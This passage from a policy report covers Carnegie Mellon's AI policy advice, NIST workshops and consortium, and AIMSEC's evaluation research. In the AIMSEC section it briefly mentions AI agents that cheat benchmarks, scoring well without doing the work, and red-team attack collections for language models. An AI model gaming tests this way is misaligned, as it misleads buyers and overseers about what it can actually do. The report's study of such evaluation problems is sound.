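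She started from the claim that most AI projects fail. She said that nearly 85% fail before deployment and nearly 40% of the rest also fail, which would leave about 9% successful. These figures need better support, because the source she cited is a newspaper article about layoffs at Amazon. Her explanation of the failures is more convincing. Some models do not perform well enough, and others cost more than they earn, do nothing useful for their users, or cause harm that the developer notices too late.

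She thought involving workers early would prevent some of this. Her main example was the hotels' room-assignment software, which could give a housekeeper several heavy check-out rooms in a row and send her back and forth with a cart weighing 200 to 300 pounds. Housekeepers, their managers, hotel executives and the software's maker all described the work differently, so a developer who listened only to the executives would have missed the problem.

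Forlizzi also recommended federal research on designing AI for workers, attention to risks before a team settles on a product, and money for digital training, especially for older workers. She warned against expecting one design to suit every workplace. In an earlier study, she had seen staff in two identical hospital wings react very differently to the same robot doing the same job. One wing treated cancer patients and the other cared for women who had just given birth.

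A speaker at the workforce forum took an opposing view in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023), arguing that job losses from AI would be manageable and that automation was critical to raising wages. The speaker was not replying to Forlizzi, and both could be right, since she was mostly concerned with the quality of the jobs that remain. A stronger objection to her plan would be that consultation slows down useful products. She answered that companies already waste a great deal on products that fail, but she offered no comparison showing that projects designed with workers succeed more often.

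### What became of the 2023 recommendations

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who had organised the forums, published a roadmap of policies for Senate committees to consider. Much of it resembles what the Carnegie Mellon witnesses had requested, though usually in a weaker form.

| Recommendation | Closest item in the Senate roadmap |
|---|---|
| Make federal agencies use NIST's framework (Krishnan) | No equivalent, though it supports funding for NIST's AI work |
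| Require labels on AI-generated content (Krishnan) | Consider incentives for companies to provide information about a file's origin |
| Require audited records of training data (Krishnan) | Evaluate whether transparency requirements are needed |
| Create a rapid response team (Krishnan) | Explore the need for a centre where companies and government share information on AI risks |
| Demand evidence from vendors (Ghani) | Ensure appropriate testing when the government buys AI |
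| Involve affected communities (Ghani) | Explore ways to consider the views of affected members of the public |
| Involve workers in design (Forlizzi) | Consult unions, employers and others as companies develop and deploy AI |
| Fund digital training (Forlizzi) | Develop legislation on training and retraining |

The roadmap did not itself change any law. The group listed Forlizzi as a participant and linked to the participants' statements, but did not attribute any policy to her. The matches with Ghani and Krishnan are also only in content and timing.

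Senators were also pursuing several of the ideas before the professors testified. At Krishnan's hearing, Senator Jerry Moran said he had already written an amendment that would require agencies to use NIST's framework. Schatz and Senator John Kennedy had introduced a bill on AI labels in July. Peters had secured a law requiring AI training for procurement officials and was trying to extend the requirement to all federal managers. In these cases the testimony may have strengthened a senator's argument, but it could not have been the source of the idea.

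Forlizzi's case is similar. Eight days after her statement, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, called for workers to be "front and center" in developing AI. But unions could make that case to senators without her. The director of the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute had attended the same forum as Forlizzi, and an official of UNITE HERE, the union that worked with her on the hotel research, attended the one that Schumer was closing.

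President Biden's executive order on AI, signed at the end of October 2023, came closest to adopting the Carnegie Mellon experts' advice. It directed the Commerce Department to develop standards for labelling AI-generated content and required some developers to share safety test results with the government. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette noted that Block Center experts had testified and met officials about the same issues, but did not credit them with any provision. The White House had announced its plans for the order in July, before Krishnan's hearing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

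### The 2025 transition memo

The Block Center's *The United States Government's Role in Harnessing Technology for Future Prosperity* was a memo to the incoming administration and Congress. Eight affiliated faculty members, including Krishnan and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, contributed to it. It has sections on science, safety, health care, education, energy and work.

For science, the memo recommended expanding the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data. It also proposed common standards for sharing experimental data, and automated laboratories that scientists could use over the internet. The grants would go to teams from many institutions, on the reasoning that the largest advances will come from combining their data.

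The safety proposals were more demanding. Agencies would rate AI models for fairness, robustness and security. Evaluation would be mandatory for high-risk uses such as health care and law enforcement, and lighter elsewhere. Legal responsibility for harm would depend on how much control the developer, the deploying organisation and the user each had over the system. The memo names NIST as one of the existing "regulatory agencies" that could do the rating. That would be a big change for NIST, whose standards are voluntary. The memo does not explain what new powers NIST would need.

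The Block Center wanted technology companies to report the emissions from the electricity their data centres actually use, instead of relying on renewable energy certificates to claim to be carbon neutral. It also proposed an AI version of the GI Bill, the law that paid for returning soldiers' education after the Second World War. Workers could retrain without leaving their jobs, and the government would subsidise employers who trained them.

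The memo is broader than the 2023 testimony and in some ways less specific. It leaves out content labels, the rapid response team and the demand that agencies use NIST's framework. Ghani is not among its listed contributors, and it makes no recommendations on government procurement. That last omission seems a missed opportunity, because a president can change many purchasing practices without Congress.

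The memo's influence would be better tested by an unusual proposal, such as its Office for AI in Higher Education, which would monitor privacy and ethics in universities' use of AI. Its more popular ideas already had other support. Senator Maria Cantwell had called for something on the scale of the GI Bill more than a year earlier, at Krishnan's hearing. The research resource already had a pilot programme and the support of the Senate roadmap. The memo also cites NAIAC's endorsement of the resource, so Krishnan was linked to both the advice and the endorsement.

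### The Tech Policy Forums

The Block Center has since begun to hold its own policy events. *Block Tech Policy Forums* reports that experts at a forum on privacy concluded that current regulation arguably fails to protect people meaningfully, that AI is worsening existing risks, and that incremental reform will not be enough. This conclusion is bolder than most of the 2025 memo, which largely recommends more money, better standards and stronger existing agencies.

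The Block Center scheduled its second forum for 29 September 2026 in Washington. The subject was recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose which posts, videos and products people see online. The programme had separate panels on political debate, on competition and platform power, and on young users. Researchers from the University of Michigan, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania were due to discuss the political effects, with Carnegie Mellon's Thomas Costello moderating.

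The forum's choice of subject suggests a change of emphasis. The 2025 memo gave recommendation engines as an example of lower-risk AI that regulators could evaluate periodically, but the forum's announcement ranks them among the most consequential technologies facing policymakers. The two positions are compatible if a system can do little harm to each user and still have a large effect on society. But a regulator who followed the memo's risk categories might check such systems too rarely to notice that effect.

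## Federally funded research with NIST and the National Science Foundation

Krishnan and Ghani both asked senators for tougher testing of AI systems, but experts have not agreed on what a good test looks like for many systems. NIST funds Carnegie Mellon researchers to work on that problem. The National Science Foundation funds others to study how AI can help officials deal with disasters and disease. The two awards total $26 million, more than ten times what the Block Center gave out in seed grants from 2019 to 2024.

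### Two workshops

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to which Carnegie Mellon faculty contributed, divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's general rules and practices. "Map" means working out what could go wrong with a particular system, "measure" means analysing how serious those risks are, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. The framework is sensible but very general, so a hospital or a city still has to work out what specific steps to take.

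In July 2023 the Block Center and NIST brought officials, companies and researchers to Carnegie Mellon to discuss real cases. The Block Center's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, a white paper published that November, describes several of them. One city's employees noticed that its software for ranking road repairs tended to favour the wealthiest neighbourhoods, but the developers would not share their code. Another case involved software that trims police body-camera footage to save storage space and could remove something important by mistake. Allegheny County described a model for allocating about 800 beds among nearly 1,000 homeless people.

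The white paper is better at identifying problems than at solving them. It recommends using the framework to find risks such as the bias in road repairs, but does not explain how a city could do so when the vendor keeps the code secret. Its most practical suggestion is to write contracts that make vendors show how they manage risk. Ghani, who helped to organise the workshop and write the paper, gave the Senate a much fuller version of that advice in September, after the workshop but before the paper. The Block Center also funded faculty projects that came out of the workshop, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk*.

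A second workshop, in late February 2024, covered red-teaming. The Block Center and the university's K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies hosted it in response to President Biden's executive order directing NIST to develop tools and tests for AI. Hoda Heidari, one of the organisers, said there were still significant questions about what AI red-teaming means, how to do it and what role it should play in regulation.

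The resulting white paper called for common standards and a working definition of red-teaming that includes its limits. It also recommended paying attention to who is on the team and testing the whole system, as Krishnan had urged in his written answers to the Senate. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Supports NIST Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* presents the paper as a contribution to national efforts but does not identify anything NIST adopted from it.

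### The consortium and its change of purpose

Earlier that month, Carnegie Mellon had joined NIST's new AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST (2024) also lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, banks, universities and civil society groups as founding members. Krishnan described the consortium as a platform for conversations about safe AI in Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Advances Trustworthy AI as Part of AI Safety Institute Consortium*.

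Members sign a research agreement with NIST that must name every employee who will take part, even informally. NIST expects them to contribute expertise in subjects such as testing, security or governance, as well as models, data or products, support for projects, and space for meetings. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted in 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Carnegie Mellon's membership therefore shows that it had access to the discussions, but not that it influenced them.

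On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it broader aims. According to NIST, it will keep some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop described the change as part of the Trump administration's move away from "safety", following the renaming of the AI Safety Institute a year earlier. However, NIST is restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

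Five other groups will work on evaluation methods, documentation, risk assessment, the weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis, and draft standards for testing. The documentation and standards groups are particularly relevant to Carnegie Mellon's advice. The documentation group will write templates for recording facts about datasets, models and tests, much like the "nutrition label" that Krishnan wanted Congress to require. The standards group will prepare "zero drafts", early texts that NIST will submit to the private organisations that develop standards. If a member's wording appeared in a published standard, that would be much clearer evidence of its influence than its name on a membership list.

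Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. By late July NIST had sent drafts to all the original members with active agreements and expected work to resume in earnest in August, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. Carnegie Mellon is on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026, but the list does not show which members have signed the amendment.

Carnegie Mellon probably signed. NIST had previously counted more than 280 members, but the October list has about 190 entries. The University of Pittsburgh, Stanford and the AI company Hugging Face were founding members and are no longer on it. If NIST removed organisations that did not sign, Carnegie Mellon's presence on the list suggests that it signed, but the others may have left for different reasons.

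The amendment also restricts what members can say in public. They may use one approved statement about the consortium and share NIST's announcements, and they must send NIST any planned opinion article for clearance. These restrictions will make the university's contribution even harder to trace.

NIST's vocabulary has changed again since May. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". In its invitation to new members, NIST now asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Governance". The other skills it lists look like ordinary AI evaluation, so the new term alone does not show that the work has changed.

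### AIMSEC's money and method

In September 2024 NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million to establish the AI Measurement Science and Engineering center (AIMSEC). NIST said the center would support the agency's research on measuring AI and help developers build safe systems consistently. AIMSEC is based at Heinz College, and Krishnan leads its research. The Block Center calls itself a key partner and presents AIMSEC as a continuation of its earlier work with NIST. That description seems fair because Krishnan, Ghani and Heidari were involved in both, but the overlap does not show that the workshops led to the grant.

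The original plan was mostly about large language models. Researchers would classify threats to these models, build a collection of attacks for testing new models, and find ways to stop a model from revealing confidential material it had memorised, even if its answers became less exact. HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, a copy of the award record from October 2024, lists an end date of 1 October 2026 but would not show any later extension.

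The university also expected AIMSEC to coordinate with several of its existing groups. One was an AI security incident response team at the Software Engineering Institute, which the institute had set up by February 2024, within months of Krishnan's request that Congress create a rapid response team. The team focuses on security threats, a narrower remit than Krishnan had proposed, but it allowed the university to try part of his idea without waiting for Congress.

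AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides evaluation into four phases: system scoping, model testing, red-teaming and field testing. A city that wants software to rank its roads for repair, for example, could use these phases together to try to avoid the bias described at the 2023 workshop.

Scoping means deciding what the software is for and what data it needs. The city might want to prevent as much damage to cars as possible, which would favour busy roads, or to bring every neighbourhood up to a minimum standard. It would also have to be careful about using residents' complaints as data, because a model trained on them could predict where people are most likely to complain instead of where the roads are worst.

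For model testing, the city could run the software on old photographs of roads that its inspectors had already rated. If the software missed 10% of badly damaged roads in rich neighbourhoods and 30% in poor ones, the city could discover the problem without seeing the code and return the software to the vendor before anyone relied on it.

Software that passed would go to a red team of technical experts and people who know about roads. They might test it on potholes filled with rainwater or partly hidden by parked cars. Finally, the city would try the system in a few districts and check which roads its crews actually repaired. Even a perfect ranking would not help poorer neighbourhoods much if managers ignored it whenever a powerful resident complained.

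AIMSEC wants developers to start evaluation earlier, by designing systems that are easy to test and collecting evidence as they build them. It argues that this would make it affordable to repeat tests when a model or its data change. If so, earlier evaluation would also reduce the cost of the continuous monitoring that Ghani recommended to the Senate.

### Checking an AI project from outside

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, an AIMSEC-funded study by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), tried to turn this kind of evaluation into a procedure that an outside assessor could follow. The paper distinguishes assurance from an audit, which it defines as mainly examining a system's results after deployment to find what is wrong. Assurance also examines how people designed and built the system, can begin before they have built anything, and should help them improve it.

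They set five requirements for such a process:

- It should examine both how a team worked and what the system produced.
- It should cover every stage of a project and everyone with a role in it, including the people the system affects.
- It should give assessors clear instructions.
- It should lead to specific recommendations.
- There should be evidence that it is usable and effective.

Earlier research by Kuehnert and others found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they worked.

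An assessor using the prototype first identifies the project's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people. A chart shows who should be responsible for what at each stage, and a set of questions helps the assessor find out whether those responsibilities were met. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

A scoring guide then describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate scores for process and outcome. For example, a team that has never considered how people do the task today gets the lowest process score on organisational fit. The criteria for the next level up serve as recommendations. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the first of which means the assessor did not have enough access to judge it.

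Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about a private company's abandoned tool for labelling business documents, and seven about a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They also gave six experts in auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation on the process and asked for their opinions.

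The interviews revealed that business leaders had pushed for the document tool despite little evidence that it was technically feasible, partly to show that the company was doing something with AI. Its developers had not consulted the intended users enough, and one designer said they had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". On the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model was affecting people but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost knowledge through staff turnover. Kim and colleagues concluded that if an organisation can do only one assessment, the start of the project may be the best time for it.

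The experts mostly found the process comprehensive and easy to understand, but one thought it was too general, and another said it suited general-purpose AI less well. A third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for an outside assessment. This is a serious problem for voluntary assurance, but a government buyer could avoid it by requiring an assessment as a condition of the contract.

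The tests covered much less than the full process. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they tested the interviews but not the assessment of outcomes. An assessor with so little material might have to choose the "inadequate access" grade. The researchers also used the first project's interviews to help write the scoring guide, then applied the guide to the same project, which made a good fit more likely.

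Kim and colleagues also did not interview anyone seeking housing. One member of the agency's staff doubted that such people would understand the questions. The researchers call their evidence exploratory and say that a real test of effectiveness would require following organisations over time to see whether the recommendations improved their systems.

NIST, AIMSEC and a Carnegie Mellon centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC funded the study. PwC is also a member of the NIST consortium, and accounting firms sell assurance, so they could profit if it became normal for AI. This is a potential conflict of interest, but the study found that companies have little incentive to buy outside assurance, which does little to promote the firms' services. The researchers have also published their materials for anyone to use.

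### Making test results mean more

An assessor still needs tests that help predict how a system will perform in use. AIMSEC lists 14 publications for 2026 on subjects ranging from transplant guidance to AI-generated stories, and several concern this problem. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* is about turning real uses of AI into test scenarios. If two vendors each choose their own tasks and both report 95% accuracy, a buyer cannot tell which product is better, or whether either would do well at the buyer's task. Shared scenarios would at least test both products on the same tasks.

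Another paper on the list, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, deals with systems that already get nearly everything right on existing tests. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000 attempts. Confirming a failure rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, because a system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row. A vendor whose system passed 1,000 tests without a mistake would have shown, with the same confidence, only that it fails less than about once in 330 attempts. The paper explores methods that need fewer tests, which could greatly help an agency with a limited budget.

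A test can also be easy to cheat. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* addresses this problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Cheating matters to buyers because an agent that gets a high score without doing the work may be useless outside the test.

### The institute for decisions in emergencies

AI-SDM focuses more on the people who use AI. In 2023, the National Science Foundation committed $20 million over five years to the institute, with machine learning professor Aarti Singh as director and Cleotilde Gonzalez, who studies human decision-making, as co-director. In *CMU Leads NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making*, Aupperlee and Kish list partners including Harvard, Howard University, Penn State, Texas A&M, the University of Washington, Boston Children's Hospital, a tribal university, a school and the non-profit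 MITRE Corporation.

It was the first of the foundation's AI institutes that Carnegie Mellon led. The university's researchers had already joined four others that started in 2021. Two focus on agriculture, one on computer networks and one on AI that assists groups such as caregivers.

Singh studies people and algorithms together because a good prediction does not guarantee a good decision. Even if a model forecasts a flood correctly, lives still depend on whether an emergency manager trusts the forecast and whether residents leave when told to. Gretchen Chapman, who studies decisions about health, made a similar point about vaccination during an outbreak. The Allegheny research on how staff used risk scores is another reason to study the two together.

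The institute planned to divide this problem among several teams. Gonzalez and Christopher Dancy of Penn State would build computer models of how people choose when time is short and information is uncertain. Aaditya Ramdas and Harvard's Ariel Procaccia would work on combining the judgements of people and AI systems that disagree about what to do or how much risk to accept.

Kun Zhang, a philosopher, would lead work on what might have happened if officials had chosen differently. An official who sends the only available medical team to one town never sees what it would have achieved in another. To learn from that choice, the official has to estimate that missing outcome. Simply comparing the two towns could mislead if the first was already in more danger.

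The researchers planned to study emergency managers and public health officials through surveys and virtual exercises, then try out tools in the field. This is a good way to find out whether people will use a system, though officials may behave differently in an exercise, when no lives are at risk.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI & Societal Issues* says the institute's researchers are contributing to projects on vaccination, blood donation and climate analysis. It does not report that a health department or emergency agency has changed a decision as a result. Under the original schedule, the foundation's support lasts until 2028 and averages $4 million a year, shared among all the partners.
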